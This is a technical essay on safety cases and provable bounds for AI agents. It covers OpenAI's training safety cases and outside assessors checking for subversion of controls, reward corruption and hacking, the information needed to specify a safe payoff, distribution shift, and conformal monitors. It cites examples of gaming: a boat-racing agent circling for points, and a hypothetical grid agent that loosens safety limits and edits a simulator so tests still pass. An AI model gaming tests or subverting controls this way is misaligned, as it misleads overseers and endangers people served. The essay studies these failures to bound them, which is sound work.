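Because a proof can't establish its own assumptions, engineers in aviation and nuclear power also write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI developers have begun to adopt the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning,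 the stage where a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigor of those in aviation will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat, track whether models recognise tests, and attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses. They should also keep tamper-proof records and monitor runs live, with alerts that can pause a run automatically. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. These measures may well prevent harm, but none of them quantifies the harm that could remain. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement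 learning, so the safety of a model's later use needs a separate argument.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) counted safety cases among the company's new processes. Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement them, as the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the four, Apollo Research, will examine whether:

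- training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' controls;
- strong tests fail to provoke subversion;
- models have attempted none during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and the doubts add up. If reviewers were 95% confident in each of the four claims, they could justify only 80% confidence that all four were true, unless they knew how the possible errors were related.

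Anyone who accepts the assumptions of a valid proof has to accept its conclusion, and a computer can check every step. A safety case also has to persuade people that the assumptions are true, and competent reviewers can disagree about that. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide safety cases with quantified guarantees, so they treat a proof as one part of a larger argument. For the fuel reserve, the proof shows that 12 units are enough if the daily chance of a fall never exceeds 0.4. The safety case would also need records to support the figure of 0.4 and a reason to think that running out of fuel is the harm that matters most. A reviewer who found no error in the proof could still refuse to approve the system if either was unconvincing.

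## The case that hard-to-specify payoffs defeat any useful bound

A safety case needs a reason to think it covers the harm that matters, and sceptics doubt that anyone can give such a reason for a capable agent. Most guarantees depend on someone's knowledge of the true payoff. If people know too little about what they want, an uncertainty set wide enough to contain the true payoff gives a vacuous bound, while a narrower set may exclude the true payoff, so its bound may be false.

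### When the agent cannot check its payoff

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an agent that observes a payoff in each state, but the observed payoff may be wrong because of a bug, a faulty sensor or tampering. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

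Suppose true payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and any corruption is possible. For every world where a state is truly worth $R(s)$, there is a mirror world where it is worth $1-R(s)$ and the corruption differs in just the way that makes the observations identical. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves the same in both. If it earns a true return of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first, it earns $t-G$ in the mirror. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest returns possible in the first world. The agent's regrets in the two worlds are then

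$$M-G\qquad\text{and}\qquad (t-m)-(t-G)=G-m.$$

The agent's regrets in the two worlds add up to $M-m$ whatever it does, so one of them is at least half of that. If $M$ is 90 and $m$ is 10, an agent with no regret in one world has a regret of 80 in the other, and no agent can keep its regret below 40 in both. Applying this to the world where $M-m$ is largest gives the *no-free-lunch theorem*: any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

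Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because if every corruption is possible, the observations carry no information about the true payoff. The theorem shows that a guarantee needs some assumption about how errors arise, but leaves open whether some such assumption is reasonable.

Limiting the number of errors is not enough by itself to give a useful bound. Suppose only two of 1,000 states are corrupt and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Suppose also that good states are plentiful (for every $x$, at most a share $x$ of the states are worth less than $x$). After exploring, the agent settles on the state that looks best. The same observations fit a world where this state is worth almost nothing and the state that looked worst is the best. The agent's regret can then be as high as 0.999 per step. This applies even to a Bayesian agent that treats the observed payoff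 only as evidence about the true one, because it has no evidence about which states are corrupt.

Randomising helps a lot here. Everitt and colleagues adapt the quantilizer to choose at random among all states whose observed payoff is at least $x$. With $q$ corrupt states out of $N$, at least $(1-x)N$ states qualify and at most $q$ of those are corrupt, so the expected true payoff per step is at least

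$$x\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-x)N}\right).$$

The best threshold is $x=1-\sqrt{q/N}$, which keeps the regret per step to at most $1-(1-\sqrt{q/N})^2$. With two corrupt states in 1,000, the agent chooses among at least 45 states and its regret per step is at most 0.087. The agent has to choose randomly among states rather than actions. If 99 actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to a good state, an agent that picks actions at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state.

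In a small grid world with one corrupt tile, a standard learning algorithm earned an average true payoff of about 0.01. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, the quantilising agent earned 0.77 at the recommended threshold of 0.8, though results varied widely between runs. With one good tile, it earned only 0.05 at that threshold, and 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2. Most tiles in this world were worth 0.1, so good states were not plentiful and the theorem's assumptions did not hold.

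A second way to recover a guarantee is to let the agent learn about a state's payoff from other states. If water in a shower short-circuits a robot's payoff sensor, the robot can't detect the fault from there, but it could ask somebody in the kitchen whether showering is useful. If at most $q$ states give false reports, a majority vote among reports from more than $2q$ states gives the true payoff. A single report from a state known to be safe is also enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent with such evidence about every state learns the true payoff, and that its average regret goes to zero. But voting corrects only errors that depend on where the agent is. If all the grid's engineers share a mistaken idea of what customers want, the majority vote will be wrong.

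### Proxies that never mislead

A proxy can also mislead when every sensor works. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. They prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true payoff does, leaving aside payoffs that rate all policies equally.

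Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so each payoff has one direction in which its return rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true payoff differ at all, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. For example, if the directions are about 8 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.99), about 4.5% of small changes in random directions move the two returns in opposite ways.

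This makes a perfect proxy almost unattainable, but a bound on exposure requires much less. A proxy may misrank thousands of pairs of policies whose true values barely differ, and an agent that maximises it may still lose almost nothing. The bounds for r-correlated proxies, for instance, can guarantee an improvement under a proxy that is hackable in this sense. The hackability result also relies on a continuous range of policies. If a designer chooses among only three policies, with true values of 0, 1 and 2, a proxy that scores them 0, 0 and 1 never reverses a comparison.

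### Payoffs learned from people

A designer who can't write the payoff down might infer it from what people do, which requires a model of how preferences lead to behaviour. One common model, *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that people choose an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $\beta$ measures how consistently they choose better actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, examine what happens if such a model is slightly wrong.

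Skalse and Abate's first result concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. With $\beta=1$, a person who values one action 0.01 more than another chooses it 50.25% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous model of behaviour has this weakness when the set of possible payoffs is unrestricted. But they measure the distance between two payoffs by how differently they rank policies, regardless of scale. The person in this example would lose only 0.01 from the mistake, so the result is less of a problem for a bound on losses than it first appears.

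A mistake about how much people discount the future can do more harm. Let $\Phi$ be any function of the state, and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the payoff for moving from $s$ to $s'$. In the discounted sum, the amount added on arriving at a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the change doesn't affect behaviour. An algorithm that assumes $\gamma=0.95$ therefore can't distinguish the original payoff from the altered one. If the person really discounts at 0.94, the terms no longer cancel, and each later visit to a state adds $0.01\,\Phi(s)$. When $\Phi(s)$ is 1,000, that is 10 per visit, which could outweigh ordinary payoffs of about 1.

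A small mistake about the dynamics has the same effect. Suppose a payoff includes a gain of 1,000 if a relay closes and a loss of 1,000 if it stays open. If the designer believes the two outcomes are equally likely, the gain and loss cancel on average. If the relay actually closes 51% of the time, they add 20 to the average payoff. Skalse and Abate prove that with either kind of mistake, however small, the error in the inferred payoff can reach about half the maximum on their scale. A wrong value of $\beta$, however, does no harm, because it only rescales the payoff.

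Each of these examples relies on payoffs with very large terms that happen to cancel. If the designer knew that $\Phi$ never exceeded 10, the wrong discount rate would add at most 0.1 per visit. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible payoffs may soften their results, but the true payoff must still be in the restricted set. A designer can also avoid the inference. The voting rule of Joshi and colleagues assumes only that the demonstrated answers are correct and requires no model of why people gave them.

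Other designers train a payoff model on people's ratings and check its average error on fresh data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri and colleagues prove that a low average error does not ensure low regret once an agent optimises the model. Suppose one command makes up 0.1% of the data, and the model scores it 1 when its true payoff is 0. If the model is right about everything else, its average error is only 0.001. But if the best other command has a payoff of 0.9, the agent will still choose the misjudged command at every step, and its regret will be 0.9 per step.

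A low enough average error bounds the agent's regret if the data cover every situation. If the rarest situation has frequency $p$ and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the model's error in any situation is at most $\varepsilon/p$, so the agent's regret per step is at most $2\varepsilon/p$. If the rarest situation occurs once in a million cases, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00000005, which no rating exercise could establish.

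Limiting how far the agent departs from the data makes the requirement more realistic. The average error under a new policy is at most the root-mean-square error on the data multiplied by $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the divergence used in the bounds for r-correlated proxies. In the example, the root-mean-square error is 0.032. A policy that issues only the bad command has a divergence of 999, so the bound allows an error of 1. For a policy with a divergence of 5, the average error is at most 0.077. Fluri and colleagues find that mismatches between error and regret can persist under commonly used penalties, so the designer has to check the divergence that a trained policy reached.

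### How many bits a safe payoff needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues make a more general argument about any fixed payoff that scores outcomes, whether a programmer writes it or a network learns it from ratings. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing such a payoff will cause a catastrophe unless the payoff contains an impractical amount of information about what people want.

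The true payoff $r^*$ gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. A designer who doesn't know the agent's environment sends the agent a message about $r^*$, and the agent turns the message into a proxy $\hat r$. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy payoff. The *mutual information* $I(r^*;\hat r)$ is the average number of bits of information that the proxy provides about the true payoff, and a message of fixed length must contain at least that many bits.

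A catastrophe is performance below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between two levels similar to baseline and orthogonal value. The first is the value of the best policy chosen in ignorance. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The second is $\bar V$, the value that results when a highly capable agent optimises a payoff unrelated to what people want and rearranges the world to suit that payoff.

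Most energy grid outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. An agent that wants fewer outages could loosen those limits, then edit the simulator so its code still passes the tests. Engineers could change the payoff to rule out either trick once they had thought of it. Marklund and colleagues accept this, but argue that there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

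**The theorem.** The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy can bring it about, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the largest value that this quantity, averaged over possible environments, takes for any outcome. Assume that the payoffs of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are unrelated to what is attainable. If the agent's expected true payoff is at least $V^\dagger$, then

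$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;d\big(V^\dagger\,\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big),$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true payoff when a capable agent optimises an unrelated one, and

$$d(a\|b)=a\log_2\frac ab+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

In a toy proof, each outcome is safe with probability 0.01 and has a payoff of 1 if safe and 0 otherwise. The outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups. The environment makes exactly one group attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. A capable agent will bring about the outcome the proxy ranks highest in that group. For the result to be safe half the time, the top-ranked outcome has to be safe in about half of the million groups. With a random ranking, it would be safe in only about 1% of them.

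Raising the chance of safety from 0.01 to 0.5 in one group takes at least

$$d(0.5\,\|\,0.01)=0.5\log_2 50+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.33\text{ bits}.$$

The payoffs in different groups are independent, so bits spent describing one group give no information about the others, and the total is the sum of the bits needed for each group. Because $d$ is convex, the designer can't reduce this total by concentrating bits on a few groups. The proxy therefore needs at least 2.33 million bits.

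That is 291 kilobytes, less than many digital photographs. A person's choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so a designer who relied only on such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them, which is expensive but possible. Having too few bits also has a gradual effect. With one million bits, the theorem limits the agent's expected payoff to about 0.28.

### Where the larger estimates come from

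Marklund and colleagues suggest that the coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes. That estimate differs from 291 kilobytes only because the inputs differ.

| Threshold | Uninformed level | Attainability | Minimum size of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | One in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | One in a million | 26 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | One in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
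| 0.5 | 0.01 | One in a billion | 291 megabytes |

The paper argues that a full record of future prompts, data and logs might take terabytes to write out, and that the designer would have to do this for a huge number of outcomes. But a designer can point to a safe outcome without writing it out. The uninformed level, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$, also has only a logarithmic effect on the information the theorem requires, so it would have to be about $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ for the theorem to require a terabyte per group. The level may be that low for raw records, since nearly all long strings of data are meaningless noise, but this is much less plausible for the features of a record that people care about.

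Attainability matters more because the bound is inversely proportional to it. Suppose the grid's logs include 1,000 random bits that no policy can influence. No exact log then has a probability above $2^{-1000}$, and the theorem requires more than $10^{301}$ bits. The random bits make no difference to anybody. They inflate the bound only because the theorem assumes that the payoff of one log gives no information about the payoff of another log that differs in only one of these bits.

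Marklund and colleagues recognise that this independence assumption is a limitation, and prove a second version that allows some generalisation. It divides the outcomes into cells, with the same payoff throughout a cell and independent payoffs across cells. The bound has the same form, but $p_{\text{att}}$ is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a cell. The random bits no longer affect the bound, because logs that differ only in those bits belong to the same cell.

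The authors argue that a cell could still be as hard to attain as a single outcome. They assume that environments are deterministic and that an agent able to attain one outcome in a cell can attain all of them. Suppose a cell holds a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million. Under their assumption, the cell is also attainable in only one environment in a million, so the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. If the outcomes were instead attainable independently of one another, the agent could reach at least one of them in 63% of environments, and the bound would fall to 3.7 bits.

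Neither case is realistic, and an energy grid probably falls somewhere between them. Similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But an agent that cannot keep hospitals powered in one way can often do it in another, so a broad cell such as "hospitals keep power" should be attainable in most environments. Limits on harm use cells of this kind, which is one reason such limits may be easier to state than a full payoff. A small lower bound means only that the theorem doesn't rule out a safe specification of practical size. The number of bits actually needed could be much higher than the bound.

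### Optimising less, or judging actions

In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues partly answer their own argument. They consider a limited agent that maximises $\lambda$ times the proxy payoff, minus a KL penalty for departing from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. A larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. They prove that however few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some $\lambda$ above zero give a better expected result than the uninformed policies, and they call this *Goldilocks' law*.

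In the proof, $\lambda$ rises slightly from zero, and the true value improves at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy value and true value among the starting policies. If the proxy is $\eta r^*$ plus independent noise, with $\eta$ above zero, this covariance is $\eta$ times the variance of the true value, which is positive as long as some starting policies are better than others. But the gain may be tiny. If $\eta=0.1$ and the true value has a standard deviation of 0.1 among the starting policies, the gain starts at only 0.001 per unit of $\lambda$.

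The theorem doesn't specify when the designer should stop optimising, and the danger returns if they optimise too much. The bounds for r-correlated proxies do give a stopping point, the divergence beyond which they no longer guarantee an improvement, but the designer has to estimate the correlation to find it.

Another reply is to judge the agent's actions instead of their outcomes, for example by training it to imitate people. The bits theorem doesn't apply to such objectives. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, whereas someone who judges actions has to recognise a good step when it happens. The grid operator may accept this limitation, because experienced engineers can assess most changes to the control software.

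### Asking during use

The theorem also assumes that the designer specifies the payoff once, before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. In the toy problem, this assumption accounts for nearly all of the 2.3 million bits. If the agent asked the designer after finding out which group was attainable, the designer would have to discuss only that group. The agent could list 128 attainable outcomes and the designer could reply with the number of a safe one, which takes seven bits. The probability that at least one of the 128 is safe is 0.72, above the threshold of 0.5. This works only if the designer can recognise a safe outcome from the agent's description and the agent asks before it acts.

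Marklund and colleagues consider learning preferences during use promising, but leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) provides a method and some evidence. Its algorithm, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts from a written proxy and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on the current payoff, and a person compares runs of that policy with runs of a reference policy. If the person prefers the engineers' usual operation to a run where the agent loosened the safety limits, the algorithm lowers the payoff for what the agent did. It leaves the proxy mostly unchanged where it already matches the person's preferences.

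One version of the algorithm has a regret bound that holds when the true return of a run is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and people prefer the better run with a probability that rises with the difference in return. When the dynamics are known, the main term of the bound on total regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\kappa d\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms, so average regret shrinks towards zero.

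The constant $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the range of returns, because when one run is far better than the other, people almost always give the same answer, which reveals little about how much better it is. If returns lie between −10 and 10, $\kappa$ is about 22,000. With ten features and hidden constants of 1, this term alone keeps the bound vacuous until about 120 million rounds.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a simpler version that the regret bound doesn't cover. They prove that if the trained policy in this version stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that every pair of possible runs is compared, and that the judgements are error-free and reflect how far each run falls short of the best possible behaviour. It doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing.

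The experiments used the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments from the tests of ORPO. The repaired payoffs led to policies that beat the reference policy in all four. With the number of comparisons allowed, the method matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned a payoff from scratch. It also did well when the reference policy was an untrained network. These results are good evidence that correcting a flawed proxy can take far less feedback than learning a payoff from scratch.

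These results are weaker evidence against the sceptics, because a program that knew the true payoff made all the comparisons. A real doctor would have to compare glucose runs of 5,760 steps each and notice what mattered. When the researchers optimised the repaired glucose payoff for longer than they had during repair, performance eventually deteriorated, which suggests that the payoff still contained errors an agent could exploit. The method also finds errors by letting a policy act on them. A blocked motorway or a badly dosed patient in a simulator harms no one, but on a live grid the first policy to be compared would be the one that optimised the uncorrected proxy.

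## What distribution shift does to a guarantee

Even with the right payoff, a bound can fail because the cases change. A certificate computed on last year's grids describes those grids, but next year the agent may work on grids with newer hardware and different patterns of demand. Some researchers think a designer can measure or limit this shift, and they loosen the bound to allow for it. Others doubt that anyone will know the shift well enough to do so, which would leave the agent either refusing to act or acting under a guarantee that may be false.

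### How much a shift can cost

Let $P$ be the distribution of cases that the evaluators sampled and $Q$ the distribution in use, and suppose every loss $L$ lies between 0 and $M$. Write $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ for their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event. Then

$$\mathbb E_Q[L]\ \le\ \mathbb E_P[L]+M\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Turning $P$ into $Q$ means moving an amount of probability equal to this distance from some cases to others. In the worst case, the probability moves from cases with no loss to cases with the maximum loss $M$, which raises the average loss by $M$ times the distance. If the certified failure rate is 2% and the distance is 0.1, the failure rate in use can be as high as 12%. The distance alone can't give a tighter bound, because every added case might be a failure. If the shift is unlimited, the distance can be 1, which makes the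 bound vacuous.

The distance is usually unknown, and it can be large even when the change looks small. Suppose a controller reads 1,000 independent, normally distributed meters, and every reading rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. The distance between the old and new readings is 0.04 for a single meter but 0.89 for all 1,000 together, so a certified bound of 2% rises to 91%.

An operator can easily record new requests, but they are of limited help until someone works out whether the agent handled each one well. Suppose a new type of relay responds differently to a familiar command, which now causes outages. The requests look the same as before, so the operator cannot detect the problem from unlabelled requests, however many are collected.

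Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that has labelled cases from the old setting and unlabelled cases from the new one. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee success unless the inputs in the two settings are similar and at least one rule the learner can choose does well in both. This holds even when the same input has the same correct answer in both settings. A useful guarantee under shift therefore requires an assumption about how the cases changed, or feedback from the new ones.

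### Reweighting the old cases

The simplest assumption is that only the mix of inputs changes, while the expected loss for any given input stays the same. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. If the designer knows the density ratio $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$, which compares how common input $x$ is in use and in the sample, the old cases give the new risk exactly:

$$\mathbb E_Q[L]=\mathbb E_P\big[w(X)\,L\big].$$

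Suppose 90% of the evaluators' tasks came from small grids, where the agent fails 1% of the time, and 10% from large grids, where it fails 11% of the time. The overall failure rate is 2%. If half the tasks in use come from large grids, the weights are 0.56 for small grids and 5 for large ones, and the reweighted failure rate is 6%. The total variation distance between the two task distributions is 0.4, so the general bound is 2% + 40% = 42%.

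After reweighting, the few tasks from large grids count for so much that the 1,000 tasks provide about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. If the sample had included no large grids, the ratio would have been infinite and no reweighting could have helped. A designer who knows only that the ratio never exceeds 5 can multiply the certified risk by 5, which gives 10% in this example, the worst case against the opponent in CVaR.

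Designers have to estimate the ratio from samples of old and new inputs, and errors in the estimate become errors in the bound. They also can't confirm the covariate shift assumption without labels. The new relay would violate it, because the same command now has a different expected loss.

When cases drift gradually, recent ones are a better guide than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023) analysed this in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that should include the right one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The designer gives each past case $i$ a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. Write $Z$ for the whole sequence of cases, including the next one, and $Z^{(i)}$ for the same sequence with case $i$ and the next case swapped. Then

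$$\Pr[\text{right answer in the set}]\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(Z,Z^{(i)}\big).$$

The sum is the *coverage gap*. It is zero when the cases are exchangeable, because a swap then does not change their joint distribution. For independent cases, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the next case.

Suppose the distribution moves by 0.0001 with each case. If the designer gives the last 1,000 cases equal weight, the gap can be as large as 10 percentage points. If each case instead gets 1% less weight than the one after it, the gap is at most about 2 points. But those weights add up to only about 100, so the method has to include every possible answer to meet an error target below 1%. The designer also has to know the rate of drift. After a sudden change, no weighting of the old cases gives a useful bound.

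### Limiting how far the cases can move

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance by which cases must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation distance, it takes into account how different the cases are. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) uses it to extend an existing bound for learned controllers.

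That bound belongs to the PAC-Bayes family, which covers controllers drawn at random from a distribution. Before seeing any data, the designer chooses a distribution $\nu_0$ over controllers. After training, the designer chooses another distribution $\nu$, and the bound adds a penalty for the difference between the two. Write $R(K)$ for the true expected loss of controller $K$ and $\hat R(K)$ for its average loss over $n$ independent trial runs. Suppose also that the loss has tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma(K)$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

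$$\mathbb E_{K\sim\nu}[R(K)]\le\mathbb E_{K\sim\nu}[\hat R(K)]+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb E_{K\sim\nu}[\sigma(K)^2]\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\nu_0)+\ln(n/\delta)\big)}{n-1}}.$$

The bound holds for every $\nu$ at once, so the designer can train and certify on the same data instead of splitting the data, as the Seldonian algorithms do. With 1,000 runs, $\sigma=0.5$ and 99% confidence, the penalty is 0.09 if training moves the distribution by 5 nats and 0.18 if training moves it by 50 nats.

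To allow for shift, Herceg and Antunes assume that the loss changes gradually. If two cases are a distance $d$ apart, the losses of controller $K$ on them differ by at most $c(K)\,d$. If the distribution in use is within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the training distribution, the expected loss rises by at most $c(K)\,\rho$. The full bound adds the average of this term, $\rho\,\mathbb E_{K\sim\nu}[c(K)]$, to the right-hand side.

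This bound can be much tighter than the total variation bound. In the example with 1,000 meters, the Wasserstein distance is about 3.2 standard deviations. If the loss depends only on the average reading and changes by at most one unit per standard deviation, $c$ is about 0.032. The loss can therefore rise by at most 0.1, whereas the total variation bound allowed almost any loss.

The penalty depends on the controller, so a designer can reduce it by training controllers that are less sensitive to disturbances. Earlier PAC-Bayes work on control added the same constant for every controller. For linear systems over a fixed number of steps, Herceg and Antunes compute bounds on $\sigma(K)$ and $c(K)$ from how strongly the controlled system amplifies disturbances.

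The assumption of gradual change fails where a small difference can trigger a large loss. With the grid's protective shutdowns, for example, two almost identical readings can have very different losses because they fall on opposite sides of a safety limit. The constant $c(K)$ is then enormous or infinite. The designer also has to choose $\rho$ without any evidence from the training data about how different the future will be.

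A controller can help keep the shift small. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) do this in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* for agents that learn from an expert's demonstrations. Such an agent's small mistakes lead it into situations the expert never demonstrated, where it makes more mistakes. If the system shrinks any deviation by 10% at each step, a constant error $e$ per step adds up to a deviation of at most $10e$. If the system instead enlarges deviations by 10% at each step, the deviation after 50 steps is more than $1{,}100e$.

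A common remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the agent reaches, but this requires an expert on call. Gahlawat and colleagues instead combine two layers of control. The upper layer deals with shift caused by imperfect imitation. It learns from the demonstrations with a method that penalises the kinds of error the system would amplify. The lower layer deals with disturbances and model errors by adjusting the agent's commands during operation so that the real system stays close to the model used in training.

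The lower layer has a certificate that the distribution of the system's states stays within a stated Wasserstein distance of the intended one. That distance follows from the design rather than from samples, and the upper layer needs no retraining. The approach requires a partly known model of continuous motion and a system stable enough for the lower layer to correct. It therefore suits aircraft and robots but would not help a coding agent that receives a new kind of request.

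### Correcting during use

If the agent finds out how its actions turned out, it can adjust its caution as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the best-known method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) works with a target error rate $\alpha$ and a current setting $\alpha_t$, where a lower setting makes the system more cautious. After each round it applies the rule

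$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. Once the setting falls to zero, the system includes every possible answer and can't make an error, so the setting never drops below $-\gamma$. Adding up the steps over $T$ rounds gives

$$\text{average error}\ \le\ \alpha+\frac{\alpha_1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

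With a target of 5%, a starting setting of 5% and a step size of 0.01, the average error over the first 1,000 rounds is at most 5.6%. This holds however the cases change, even if an adversary picks them.

The average covers all rounds, though, including those where the agent abstains, so the failure rate among accepted requests can be much higher, as with CORA's target. ACI also requires prompt feedback on whether each action was an error. That is realistic for a maths answer with an automatic checker, but much less so for a change to a grid that might cause an outage months later.

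Operators often want a limit on failures among the actions the agent takes, and they want to check it at any time. Testing repeatedly with an ordinary confidence bound doesn't work, because each test is another chance for a false pass. *Anytime-valid* methods avoid this problem by treating the evidence as winnings from a bet. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the failure rate is below $\alpha$. After each case it multiplies its wealth by

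$$1-b_t\,(F_t-\alpha),$$

where $F_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and $b_t$ is the size of the bet, fixed before the result is known. If the failure rate is really $\alpha$ or more, the expected wealth never rises. By the argument that bounded the fuel reserve, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, apply this to language models that answer questions in hospitals, law firms and similar organisations. Their method, CSA, runs a separate bet for each of 15 confidence thresholds and uses the most permissive threshold that has passed. Suppose the target is 5%, every bet is 0.5 and a threshold passes once its wealth reaches 300. A threshold then passes after 231 successes in a row, and each failure cancels out about 26 successes.

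To move to a more permissive threshold, CSA needs verification results for the answers it currently withholds. Khosravi and Huo therefore run an automatic verifier on every answer, including those the user never sees. If the verifier checks only released answers, the guarantee still holds, but the threshold can never become more permissive. Checking a random 10% of answers also preserves the guarantee, but certification takes up to about ten times as long.

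The safety theorem assumes that, as the distribution shifts, a more permissive threshold never has a lower failure rate than a stricter one, and a threshold that has become safe stays safe. A sudden deterioration would break the second assumption, and in the basic version the threshold would still be certified because certification is permanent. Another version cancels all certificates at regular intervals and needs roughly 100 to 400 rounds of new evidence after each restart.

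*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) describes a different monitor, which can withdraw a threshold as soon as the evidence worsens. It keeps an upper limit on the failure rate at each threshold, valid at all times, and answers only while that limit is below the target. The limit is much looser than one from a single test. For one threshold at 90% confidence, 1,000 cases without a failure give an upper limit of 4.4% with Kotte's settings, compared with 0.23% from an ordinary binomial bound. The limits have to be looser still when the monitor tracks many thresholds.

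The limit applies to an average over past cases, so a good record delays the alarm. Suppose the target is 10% and the failure rate jumps to 50% after those 1,000 cases. The monitor would stop the agent only after about 135 more cases, about 67 of which would be failures.

Kotte also proves that if the agent learns only the results of the answers it gives, no method can guarantee a failure rate among those answers below the target under every shift. An adversary can wait for the first answer and make it a failure, so the only safe policy is never to answer. Kotte presents feedback on withheld answers as the solution, but the same adversary defeats a monitor that receives this feedback. The monitor's theorem holds because it bounds a different average, taken over all cases above the threshold, including those where the agent withheld its answer.

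### How much an agent has to refuse

Even a perfect monitor can't make a poor agent reliable without refusing some cases. Let $\mu$ be the agent's average loss if it acted on every case, $\alpha$ the target for the cases it accepts, $M$ the largest possible loss and $p$ the share it accepts. The accepted cases contribute at most $\alpha p$ to the overall average and the refused ones at most $M(1-p)$, so

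$$\mu\le\alpha p+M(1-p),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad 1-p\ \ge\ \frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}.$$

Kotte calls this the *abstention floor*. If the agent would fail on 20% of cases, the target is 5%, and $M$ is 1, it must refuse at least 15.8% of cases. More calibration data can't lower the floor, because it applies even to an agent that knows all the relevant probabilities.

An agent can refuse as little as the floor allows only if it recognises its worst cases almost perfectly. Real agents have to refuse more, for two reasons. First, losses may be spread out instead of concentrated in a few complete failures. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 0.25, the floor is one third, but the agent has to refuse half the cases even if it ranks them perfectly. Second, the agent's confidence may not predict its losses well. If confidence is unrelated to loss, every accepted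 group has the same average loss $\mu$, so the agent has to refuse everything.

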